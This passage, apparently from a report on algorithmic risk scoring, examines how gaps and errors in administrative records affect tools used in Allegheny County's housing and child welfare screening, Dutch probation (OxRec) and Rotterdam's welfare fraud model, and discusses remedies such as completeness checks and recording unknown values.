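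The new outcome has the same weakness, although it requires only one contact, while the centre's trial models mostly required several. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a one-day county count in which 83% of homeless people were in shelters. The rest enter the data only if they use a shelter later or an outreach worker records them. Someone like Luis, who sleeps on friends' sofas, may never appear in it. Still, the updated AHA was about as good as the old one at finding people at risk of death. About 4.4% of people who scored 8 to 10 on the new version died, compared with 4.5% on the old one.

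The new outcome also shifts high scores from women to men. Women's share of single people scoring 10 falls from 30% to 23%, and their share of families scoring 7 or more, the families most likely to get housing, falls from 83% to 71%. The county attributes this to a real difference in risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women were homeless again within a year. But those figures are based only on shelter stays and outreach contacts. If homeless women stay with relatives or friends more often than men do, the records understate women's risk. The county concluded that the update does not substantially shift who gets housing, but this is hard to reconcile with the drop of almost a quarter in women's share of the top score among single people. Women were also the group that Castillo and colleagues had asked the county to monitor.

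The racial shares changed little. The county's documents are inconsistent about whether race is now an input. The January 2026 report lists race and ethnicity among the facts its analysts considered for the models, while the FAQ from the same month says the AHA does not use race.

Despite these changes, the survey still uses questions chosen to predict the original three harms. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the survey's AUC for future homelessness is only 55%. A newcomer who is likely to stay homeless, but has no history of hospital stays, emergency visits or jail, could therefore get a low score from both the records and the survey.

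## Child welfare screening: the dispute over public-service records and what studies found

Allegheny County also uses its data warehouse to score reports of child maltreatment, but here a high score usually leads to an investigation rather than an offer of housing. A gap in the records can spare a family needless scrutiny or leave a child in danger when an investigation might have helped.

### How the screening tool works

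The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. State law already required the county to investigate every referral that alleges abuse, so the tool guides decisions only on the others, which mostly allege neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the county investigated 44% of those referrals between 2010 and 2019. A hotline worker, called a screener, talks to the caller, looks up the family in the warehouse and runs the tool before recommending whether to investigate.

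The software estimates the chance that each child will enter foster care within two years if the county investigates. It uses past referrals, birth records and data from the courts, the jail and other county services on everyone named in the referral. Race is not an input. The software turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about 5% of the children in the county's test data. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, a high-risk notice appears instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. The staff who investigate do not see the score.

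Showing only the highest score among a household's children gives larger families higher scores. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit led by the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a call about a five-year-old who scores 5 but whose household counts as high-risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18. If every child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of a high-risk notice. The real figure is lower because siblings have similar records. In county data from 2010 to 2014, the current rule would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high-risk. Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

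### Families who pay for private care

The best-known criticism of the tool comes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. The county's data covers parents who use Medicaid, public clinics and cash benefits, but includes almost nothing about parents who pay for therapy or drug treatment themselves. Eubanks argues that the tool therefore treats the use of public services as a sign of danger and gives poor families higher scores than better-off families with the same problems. The ACLU likewise notes in its audit that families who get disability-related care privately are probably missing from this data.

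The theory of under-reporting supports this argument, and so does the simulated county birth model, which selected more Medicaid families after researchers erased other families' behavioural health records. The size of the effect depends on who gets reported to the hotline, because the tool scores only those families. In the audit's data, 97% of Black households and 80% of other households included someone who had been eligible for public benefits at some time. Most reported families therefore appear in the county's records to some extent, and those with no benefits history are mostly not Black. But a family with a benefits record can still have an incomplete file, as Dana Reyes's case shows.

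### Entries that never expire

The ACLU's auditors analysed the version of the model that the county was using in 2021. They object to what they call "ever-in" inputs, which record whether a person has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for a public benefit. Such an entry can be accurate and still be stale. A parent who spent one night in jail twenty years ago, without a conviction, keeps the flag for life. The flags are also more common in Black households:

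| At least one person on the referral has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation data, its AUC fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. Removing all the ever-in inputs had the same small effect. The auditors conclude that keeping such inputs is a policy choice that the county cannot justify by accuracy alone. That seems fair, but AUC measures accuracy across all scores and the county acts mainly on the highest ones, so a model with nearly the same AUC could still be more or less accurate for families who score above 18.

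Removing the ever-in flags also did little to reduce the disparity. Among referrals with five or more people on record, the model put 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households in the high-risk group, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the flags, the gap was 15.6 points. Other inputs probably took over some of the flags' weight, as shelter stays did for missing treatment episodes in the theoretical example.

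The same version of the model had three behavioural health inputs: whether the alleged victim had a behavioural health history in the county's data, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how long ago a parent had last used these services. The auditors found that, among people whose entries were otherwise identical, those whose alleged perpetrator had such a history scored up to three points higher, for example 18 instead of 15. A parent who saw a private therapist would not receive the extra points.

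The audit shows which families the model scores higher, but not whether those scores are too high. To test that, the auditors would have needed a measure of danger that, unlike foster placement, does not depend on the agency's own decisions.

### The county's defence

The county and the tool's developers compare the tool with screeners who have no score. Before 2016, screeners could open the same records, and they often knew the child's race. The county gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and had no way to tell whether they had checked the records. They rarely learned what later happened to a family, so they had little chance to improve. The tool uses the same records and the same weights for every family. An ethics review the county commissioned in 2017 described such models as more accurate and more transparent than the alternatives, and the county agreed.

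Unaided screeners treated Black and white families differently. Before the tool, the county investigated referrals involving Black children about 11 percentage points more often than referrals involving white children. When researchers later calculated scores for these referrals and compared those with the same score and similar circumstances, the gap was about 6 points. This is a good argument against returning to unaided judgment, but it does not answer Eubanks's objection, because a model that applies the same weights to uneven records still produces uneven scores.

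Critics have also asked what would happen if the county followed every recommendation the tool made. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than staff decisions. According to the Pulitzer Center, a US journalism organisation, at an overall rate similar to the county's, the tool alone would have recommended investigating two thirds of Black children and about half of other children. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison purely theoretical because the tool was not designed to run without people. Both sides may be right, since the tool could widen the racial gap if used alone and still help screeners narrow the gap they produced without it.

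### What changed when the tool arrived

Rittenhouse and colleagues tested whether it did narrow the gap, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 in which screeners had a choice. They calculated

effect = (Black rate − white rate after August 2016) − (Black rate − white rate before)

and adjusted most of their estimates for the type of allegation, who made the call, the children's ages and other details. To compare referrals across the whole period, they used the third version of the model to score referrals back to 2013.

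| Outcome | Black–white gap before (points) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Investigation, same score and circumstances | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Removal from home within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 |

The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. Another reform in 2016, or a change in drug use that affected one group more, could break that assumption. To check the result for removals, the researchers compared the referrals with abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score. Any other change affecting Black families across the whole system should have appeared in the abuse referrals too. This comparison gave a similar reduction of 1.7 points, but it was significant only at the 10% level, partly because the county had expunged abuse referrals from before 2015.

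The overall gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the tool's first year and then widened again. The gap stayed smaller among cases scored 18 to 20, which suggests that the rule requiring a supervisor to approve exceptions did more to reduce it than the score itself.

The researchers also measured errors as shares of all referrals. Misses, meaning referrals that the county did not investigate and that led to foster care within six months, fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Investigations that led to no foster placement within six months fell by about 4% for both groups. The proportionally larger drop in misses for white children suggests that the gap narrowed partly because the county investigated more high-risk white families. NCCPR (2019), a campaign group critical of child protection agencies, had already objected that disparities in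 opened cases had shrunk because more white families had cases. Whether that is progress depends on whether their children were in danger, and the fall in misses is some evidence that they were.

(Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool and still work with the county on other projects.)

A smaller racial gap does not show that the records are equally good for all families. Suppose a county receives 100 referrals about Black families, all of whom use public services, and 100 about white families, half of whom use private care instead. Without a tool, screeners investigate 50 of the Black families and 40 of the white families, 20 from each half. With a tool, they investigate 46 Black families and 44 white families, 32 from the half that uses public services and 12 from the half that uses private care. The racial gap shrinks from 10 percentage points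 to 2, but a 40-point gap opens between the two groups of white families (64% versus 24%). Rittenhouse and colleagues compared families by race, not by whether they used public services, so their results cannot rule this out.

Their count of misses also mostly leaves out harm to children nobody reports again. These misses could be more common in families that teachers, police and clinics see less often.

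### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) avoided some of these problems by running an experiment. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five workers decide together which referrals to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, software randomly determined, by household, whether teams could see a score for each of 4,681 children. Workers did not have to look at the score, and no score triggered an investigation by default. They recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

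The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on child welfare staff's decisions. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer admissions for injury, or about 0.03 fewer per child, but the p-value was 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned this last test in advance.

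Hospital records also have gaps, but random assignment should spread them evenly between the two groups unless the tool changed how often families sought care. Total hospital visits did not change significantly.

The results for particular groups are much weaker. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had more signs of harm than other children when workers had no score, and these differences were 50% to 80% smaller when workers had one. None of the reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn it because of a software error. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children, and the gap nearly disappeared when teams had the tool.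 But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have contained as few as 23 children.

Workers with the tool did not investigate more families overall or shift towards families with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of searching through a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed. In simulations, workers with a score did better than a rule based on the score alone, which would have put more Hispanic and low-income children under investigation.

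That simulation is the closest the trial comes to testing Eubanks's charge. The Colorado model relied mostly on past contact with child protection, so the trial provides little evidence about the jail and behavioural health records at issue in Allegheny.

### Māori children and data linkage in New Zealand

New Zealand researchers have studied similar models for more than a decade. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children* describes an early one, built at the University of Auckland, that covered only children whose families had contact with the benefit system before the child was two. These children made up 83% of those with substantiated maltreatment findings by age five. The model was meant to direct early help, so it would have left out the other 17%.

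Linking more records could cover some of those children. *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) found that agencies could link the necessary data, but that the links contained errors and any working system would need a process for reviewing them.

In the doctoral thesis *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, Barmomanesh (2025) examined how linking records affects different ethnic groups, using a national research database that joins records on child protection, benefits, criminal sentences and mental health, among others. Barmomanesh compared the calibration and AUC of models at five levels of linkage for Māori, Pacific and other children, then adjusted a model to reduce differences in error rates between Māori children and the rest. Barmomanesh concluded that both the choice of linked data and the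 type of model affect the balance between accuracy and fairness, and that equalizing error rates can conflict with calibration.

Linking more records therefore does not guarantee fairer scores. Benefit and sentencing records add detail mainly about families who have dealt with the agencies that keep them, and Māori children are already over-represented in New Zealand's care system. The thesis also measured error against recorded child protection events, which are only a proxy for harm.

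### The fault that showed staff the wrong scores

From its launch until February 2019, Allegheny's tool had a fault that sometimes returned a zero in place of the correct count or flag when the software looked up a family during a live referral. The fault was in effect an accidental experiment in deleting data, with real families and with staff who did not know about it.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, up to December 2017. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. The wrong ones were more often too low than too high, which would be expected if most of the false zeros replaced signs of trouble.

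Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones:

- When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the referrals whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others.
- They investigated 66% of all referrals that the tool marked as high-risk, but 57% of those that it had marked by mistake.
- Among referrals that should have had a high-risk notice, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

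Investigators offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of other families in that range. So the extra investigations seem to have found families with problems.

Staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong. A screener who hears an alarming call about a family with a long history may want to investigate whatever the score is, and the results would look much the same if staff gave the score limited weight. They did not ignore it, though. Staff investigated 58% of the referrals that deserved a high-risk notice before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

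Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, controlling for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral whose score was too low than one with the same displayed score and no error, but only about 4 points less likely to investigate one whose score was too high. Staff thus compensated for missing signs of trouble better than they protected families from inflated scores. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger.

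Newer screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners, who had worked without the tool. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for newer screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. But experience made no clear difference to how well staff compensated for errors. When a score was too low and no high-risk notice applied, the investigation rate rose by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for newer ones and 14 for temporary staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues had wondered whether people who had never worked without the tool would be less able to correct it, but these results show no sign of that in its first two years.

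The fault is a limited guide to the effects of missing records because the correct information was still in the county's database, where a screener could open it. A screener could not look up records the county never received, such as those of Dana's private hospital stay, and would learn of that stay only if the caller or Dana mentioned it.

### Wrong scores by race

The fault made scores too high more often for referrals involving white children than for those involving Black children, which made the screeners look biased. Among referrals with the same displayed score, they investigated those involving Black children 3.5 percentage points more often, but the difference fell to 0.2 points once Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for whether each score was wrong. In 2019, after the repair, the gap at the same score was 5.5 points, and it fell to 0.7 points after adjustment for the details of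 each referral, the month and the supervisor.

The unequal errors also complicate the evidence that the tool narrowed racial gaps. If the fault tended to inflate white families' scores relative to Black families' scores, it could have produced part of the narrowing. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the fault does not affect their main analysis, because they used recalculated scores and the displayed scores were generally close to the right ones. Recalculating the scores corrects their measure of risk, but screeners had still seen the displayed scores when they made their decisions. However, the gap among the highest-risk referrals stayed small through 2019, which suggests that the fault was not the main cause of the narrowing.

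Nobody has shown whether staff correct wrong scores equally well for Black and white families. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared overall investigation rates by race before and after the launch, and found that the tool did not significantly change the disparity. Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether the effect of race on screeners' decisions varied with their experience, and found no evidence that it did. Neither study tested whether a score that was five points too high was more likely to lead to an investigation when the family was Black. The data for such a test exist, since the county has both the displayed and the correct scores for about 12,000 referrals involving Black or white children.

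### How caseworkers explain away a score

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. Teams with access to the tool looked at the score only after discussing the case, and moved on if it matched their view. They found mid-range scores unhelpful, and one worker called them "useless".

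When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for a flaw in the tool. One of their most common complaints was that it relied on history, which they thought made scores too low for families new to the system and too high for families with long files. One team decided not to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. In another case, a parent had injured a child, and a caseworker remarked that the score would have been 1 if the family had had no record. These are sensible ways to treat outdated or sparse records. A high score changed the team's decision in only two cases, and the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions.

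But the caseworkers' corrections were partly guesswork. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the Douglas County tool does not use parents' criminal records. The ACLU audit describes a similar problem in Allegheny, where some screeners said they disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty. They could not be sure, because the tool does not show them the values behind the score. The Douglas County teams also never questioned a score that matched their own opinion, so they would have missed any error they shared with the records.

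## Official inspections and investigations of systems in use

Douglas County's caseworkers could doubt a score but not see how the software had calculated it. Inspectors and journalists sometimes can, if an agency gives them the program code, the model's weights or the training data. This access can reveal the cause of an error, which outside statistics rarely show. If prisoners reoffend more often than their scores predict, for example, the training data may be old, staff may be entering facts wrongly, or a programmer may have made a mistake, as with the false zeros in Allegheny County. Only someone who reads the code can check directly for a programming mistake.

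Inspections are weak evidence of how common such faults are, because inspectors tend to choose systems that already look doubtful, and journalists depend on what agencies will release. Both inspectors and journalists usually examine the scores without finding out what happened to the people scored.

### A probation tool with swapped formulas

The three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. Since 2018, their staff have used OxRec, a tool from the University of Oxford that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. A probation worker answers 13 questions on matters such as age, past violence, work, income and drug use. The software gives separate percentages for any reoffending and for violent reoffending. For any reoffending within two years, a risk below 30% counts as low and a risk of 50% or more counts as high.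 Staff used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

The Dutch justice inspectorate chose to examine the tool partly because critics had already called some of its inputs discriminatory. It published its findings on 12 February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), or "Risky use of algorithms". Inspectors read the program code, the design documents and the history of changes to the code. They found three mistakes, all present since 2018:

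- The software used the prisoners' formula for people who were not in prison, and the other formula for prisoners. This made scores too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- It classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they got the prisoners' formula after all, so the two mistakes cancelled out.
- When predicting any reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users' scores too low.

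The third mistake is small. In this type of model, drug misuse raises the predicted rate of reoffending by 77% with the correct weight and by 67% with the wrong one. A drug user whose risk should be 40% would score about 38%.

The published formulas were correct, so studying them could not have exposed these mistakes. The law professor Gijs van Dijck evaluated OxRec in 2020 from the research behind it, which could not show what the probation service's software was doing. According to Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, he criticised the tool's wide margins of error and the risk of unequal treatment, and advised the courts to stop using it for the time being. Regular comparisons of scores with later offences might have shown that something was wrong, but the probation service made none after 2018.

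### What the 21% figure measures

To estimate the effect of the faults, the Inspectorate listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It scored each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did:

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a score that was too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate (percentage points) | 4.9 | 1.0 |
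| Average overestimate (percentage points) | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Risk category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Risk category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For any reoffending, the last two rows add up to about 21%. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported this as the system being wrong 20% of the time, and ministers also spoke of 21% of cases. The figure is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of real people. Each answer to a question appears equally often in a list of all combinations, so about half of the hypothetical people in it have a severe mental illness, compared with a few percent of real offenders.

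The Inspectorate's conclusion that OxRec mostly underestimated risk also may not hold for the people staff assessed. The swap lowered prisoners' scores and raised other people's, so if most of the service's clients were not in prison, scores that were too high may have been more common in practice than in the simulation.

Part of the 21% also comes from the probation service's deliberate decision to drop migration background, an input in the original tool, because using it would have been direct ethnic discrimination. The simulation treated the original version as correct, so it counted the effect of dropping this input as an error. It also compared scores with what the developers intended, not with actual reoffending, so a score it counted as correct could still be a wrong prediction of whether the person would reoffend.

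Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed the findings in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Fazel attributed the errors to the local software, which the developers had no part in, and said the Inspectorate had overstated the errors' effect. In the developers' own simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1 percent.

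The two simulations do not necessarily conflict. In the Inspectorate's figures for any reoffending, the average error is only about 2 percentage points because overestimates partly cancel underestimates, so errors for individuals can be much larger. It is unclear from Fazel's reply whether opposite errors also cancelled out in the developers' figure. Fazel's simulation would be the better guide to the average error if its 100,000 people resembled real clients, but neither simulation shows how many people were put in the wrong risk category.

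### Old data from another population

OxRec would have had problems even with faultless software. Its weights come from data on 37,100 people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applies them to suspects and people with community sentences as well as prisoners.

Before the service adopted OxRec, the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers multiplied everyone's prediction by the same factor to match the Dutch average. Fazel told NL Times that this revision makes it wrong to say the tool relies on old Swedish data, but the Inspectorate points out that the tool still uses the Swedish weights.

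Both statements are accurate, but the revision corrected only the average predicted risk. Suppose the Swedish weights predict a risk of 60% for one group and 40% for another of equal size, while the true Dutch rates are 20% and 30%. Halving the predictions gives 30% and 20%. The average is now right, but both groups' scores are wrong and the lower-risk group still has the higher score. Because the revision left the ranking unchanged, it could not improve OxRec's AUC, which was 75% in Sweden and 68% in the Dutch test.

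The Dutch version also defines 11 of the 13 inputs differently. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff also count volunteering and looking after children as employment. A full-time parent therefore gets a weight estimated from paid workers, and nobody has checked whether it suits parents. The developers suggested that such changes may have made the tool less accurate.

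The Inspectorate found similar problems, though no coding faults, in three tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The best known, STATIC-99R, is based on mostly North American data from 1957 to 2007, and its only Dutch test used data from 1995 to 2002. The service had no evidence that anyone had tested the other two on Dutch offenders.

### A mental illness that staff cannot enter

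The original OxRec also has an input for severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch version omits this input because the Dutch test data lacked the information, so the formula treats everyone as free of such illness. Staff cannot correct this even when they know that a client has psychosis. The effect is the same as a false zero in a county's hospital records, but here the gap comes from the tool's design.

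People with severe mental illness therefore score too low. Fazel expects the effect to be minimal because no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have such an illness. This is reasonable for the average score, but 3% of 43,500 assessments a year is about 1,300, and the error affects only this group.

Probation advice can influence whether a court detains someone, and it can also recommend treatment as a condition of a sentence. A score that underestimates risk might therefore keep a man with psychosis out of prison, or it might leave him without treatment.

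The service handled migration background differently. Everyone gets 30.75% of the weight for having one, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. This keeps the average score right if the share in the Netherlands is similar, but the value is wrong for every individual.

### Neighbourhood and income

The third kind of fault concerns inputs that may put some groups at a disadvantage even when staff record them correctly. OxRec uses a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood, both of which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards as likely proxies for race or nationality. The Institute accepts them only under strict conditions, for example that they make the tool substantially more accurate and that no reasonable alternative exists. The Inspectorate found that the service had not met these conditions and concluded that the current use of the two inputs is prohibited.

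The probation service had offered the reassurance that the neighbourhood score changes predictions by only 0% to 2% on average, but such a small effect also suggests that the tool could do without the score. The effect of removing income is unknown. The Inspectorate assessed which inputs the law allows. It did not compare error rates for people with and without a migration background, so its findings do not establish which group's scores are less accurate.

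The Inspectorate also recommends retraining the model, which is the proper way to remove an input. But retraining could make the neighbourhood and income problem worse. The Swedish weights for these inputs came from a model that also included each person's migration background. If analysts fit a new model without migration background, some of its weight may shift to neighbourhood and income.

### Effects on advice and sentences

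The software showed staff the OxRec result immediately before it asked for their final judgment. The result and the judgment matched in 78% of cases, though some staff would have reached the same judgment without the tool. A training podcast compared staff's own judgment to tossing a coin. Inspectors interviewed five probation workers and heard that OxRec counted as much as their own view and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some said they could certainly depart from it. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate, but they did not examine how the scores had affected advice or sentences.

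The Inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using the tool until 12 February 2026. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), State Secretary Rutte told parliament that the service would bring OxRec back once it had made all the improvements, and that colleagues would check each other's assessments until then. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), Rutte's successor, Van Bruggen, told the lower house that an earlier pause had not been feasible because staff first needed new working arrangements.

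Both state secretaries said that nobody can establish whether the errors led to different advice, because a person's judgment cannot be reconstructed afterwards. Another member of parliament asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier sentence because of an algorithm's estimate. Van Bruggen answered that no such cases were known, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026). That answer offers little reassurance if such cases cannot be identified. DutchNews.nl reported that the probation director Jessica Westerik could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

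It may be impossible to reconstruct one worker's judgment, but researchers could still estimate the average effect of wrong scores on advice. If the service kept the answers to the 13 questions, they could recalculate every score and count how many real clients had been in the wrong category. Among clients with the same correct score, they could then compare the advice given when the screen showed that score with the advice given when it showed a wrong one. Cheng and Chouldechova used a similar comparison to study the faulty scores in Allegheny County. Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026) reports that the Dutch economic planning bureau CPB said in September 2026 that researchers can reliably measure the social effects of algorithms, and that good predictions do not automatically lead to better results.

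In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the page *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 16 February 2026, lists the tool as "in development" and mentions a new test under way on Dutch data. Van Bruggen promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the benefit rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had their homes visited by investigators, who reportedly counted toothbrushes. People could lose some or all of their benefits over small mistakes.

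Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for models of this kind. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to release both its code and the trained model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but it sent a web file with charts of each input. The file's source code turned out to contain the real data, without names, so the reporters could run the city's own model on real records.

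The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs. Some were facts, such as a person's age or how long they had lived at an address, and others were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance. Suppose two caseworkers each see 100 similar clients, and one describes 40 of them as unkempt while the other describes only 10 that way. If the model treats an unkempt appearance as a sign of fraud, 30 more of the first caseworker's clients get a higher score because of who interviewed them. A survey or insurance claims can reveal a hospital stay missing from the records, but no outside source can show which caseworker was right.

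The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, who did not represent all welfare recipients. The way a city chooses whom to investigate can make two groups look different in the data when they are not. Suppose 10% of young recipients and 10% of older recipients break the rules. The city investigates 100 older people at random and finds 10 violations. It investigates 100 young people after tip-offs and finds 40. A model trained on these 200 cases would rate young people as four times as risky as older people.

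The outcome was also flawed because it counted honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. People who read Dutch poorly may make more mistakes on forms, in which case the model would learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of fraud.

The reporters tested the model in two ways. First, they compared how many people in each group had scores in the top 10% of the training data. Second, they copied the data and changed a single entry for each person. For example, they listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, then scored both copies. Any difference between a person's two scores came from the gender entry alone. They repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the training data, in case the model behaved unusually on records it was trained on.

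Scores were higher for women, young people, parents, and people who shared a home, were short of money or had an addiction. The reporters also built typical profiles, such as a mother with money problems and a migrant man in crowded housing. Both profiles' scores rose as the reporters added these traits, and rose further when they made the person young and a poor speaker of Dutch.

These tests show who was more likely to face an investigation, but not whose scores were wrong. The reporters could not calculate false positive rates because the city did not release data on how many people in each group had broken the rules. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If 100 random investigations would find 20 violations, 100 guided by such a model would find about 30, and the other 70 would find none.

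The city's code included a check for whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among high scores, but the city told the reporters it had not used this check. The city said it had suspended the model after similar internal tests found bias it could not remove.

### When records kept for help reach investigators

A high score can bring both help and scrutiny. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit, and has offered them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the agency had found most of them through the algorithm. In May 2025, the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that staff who look for fraud could read the advisers' notes. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst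 Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

The warning was about who could see the records, not whether they were less accurate for some groups. But who can see the records affects who is harmed when they are incomplete. If the algorithm misses a parent because their file is incomplete, they are not offered help. A parent who accepts help, however, may end up with a fuller file that fraud investigators can read.

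## Duties to check, correct and limit the use of records

The Dutch probation service used OxRec for years without comparing its scores with later offences. Nobody knew that anything was wrong, so no statistical repair could have helped. Other remedies change how agencies handle their records. Agencies can check records before building a model, mark what is unknown, let old entries expire, and let people correct their own files. Researchers have rarely tested these remedies directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies of the defects in the records.

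### Checking completeness by group

Before it builds a model, an agency can find out from an outside source what happened to a sample of people, then count how many of those events are in its own files. Suppose Dana Reyes's county surveys 1,000 adults about the past year, and all of them answer correctly:

| | On Medicaid | Privately insured | New to the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 400 | 400 | 200 |
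| Had a psychiatric stay | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Stay is on file | 36 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 6 (30%) |
| Had a steady job | 120 | 320 | 100 |
| Job is on file | 60 (50%) | 80 (25%) | 10 (10%) |

The missing stays make privately insured people and newcomers look safer than they are, and the missing jobs make them look riskier. A check that covered only signs of trouble would not find the missing jobs. The county also needs the same counts for the outcome it wants to predict. It has to sample from the whole population, because a sample from its own warehouse would never include Dana's brother Luis.

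The main drawback is the size of the survey. Only 20 privately insured people in the table had a stay, so the 20% figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. To cut that to 5 points, the county would need about 250 such people, which means surveying nearly 5,000 people with private insurance. Totals from private insurers would be cheaper, if the insurers agreed to share them.

Allegheny County ran a simple check of this kind for its 2025 housing update. It found that most assessments of clients whose race was recorded as "other" or missing were not in the Medicaid group, but it trained two of its models on that group anyway. A check protects people only if the agency decides beforehand which results would stop it from going ahead.

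### Recording "unknown" separately from "none"

A false zero does damage partly because it looks like a fact. Dana's county could often easily avoid entering one, because it knows which months she was on Medicaid. For every other month, it could enter "unknown" for hospital stays instead of zero.

In the treatment example, group B has 75 people whose records show no treatment, but 25 of them had treatment that a private insurer paid for. Marking all 75 as unknown would correct their average score, but the county would still miss 62.5% of the group's crises. The benefit is that staff can then ask those 75 people whether they had treatment, without having to ask the other 125 people in the two groups, whose records are complete. The share of crises missed falls to 25% if all 25 treated people report their treatment, and to 40% if only 15 do.

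The mark can also make predictions worse, as flags for missing values did in simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues when the values were missing because patients had poor access to care. Staff may also choose "unknown" to save time. For older records, the county can add the mark only where it still has dates of insurance coverage or similar information.

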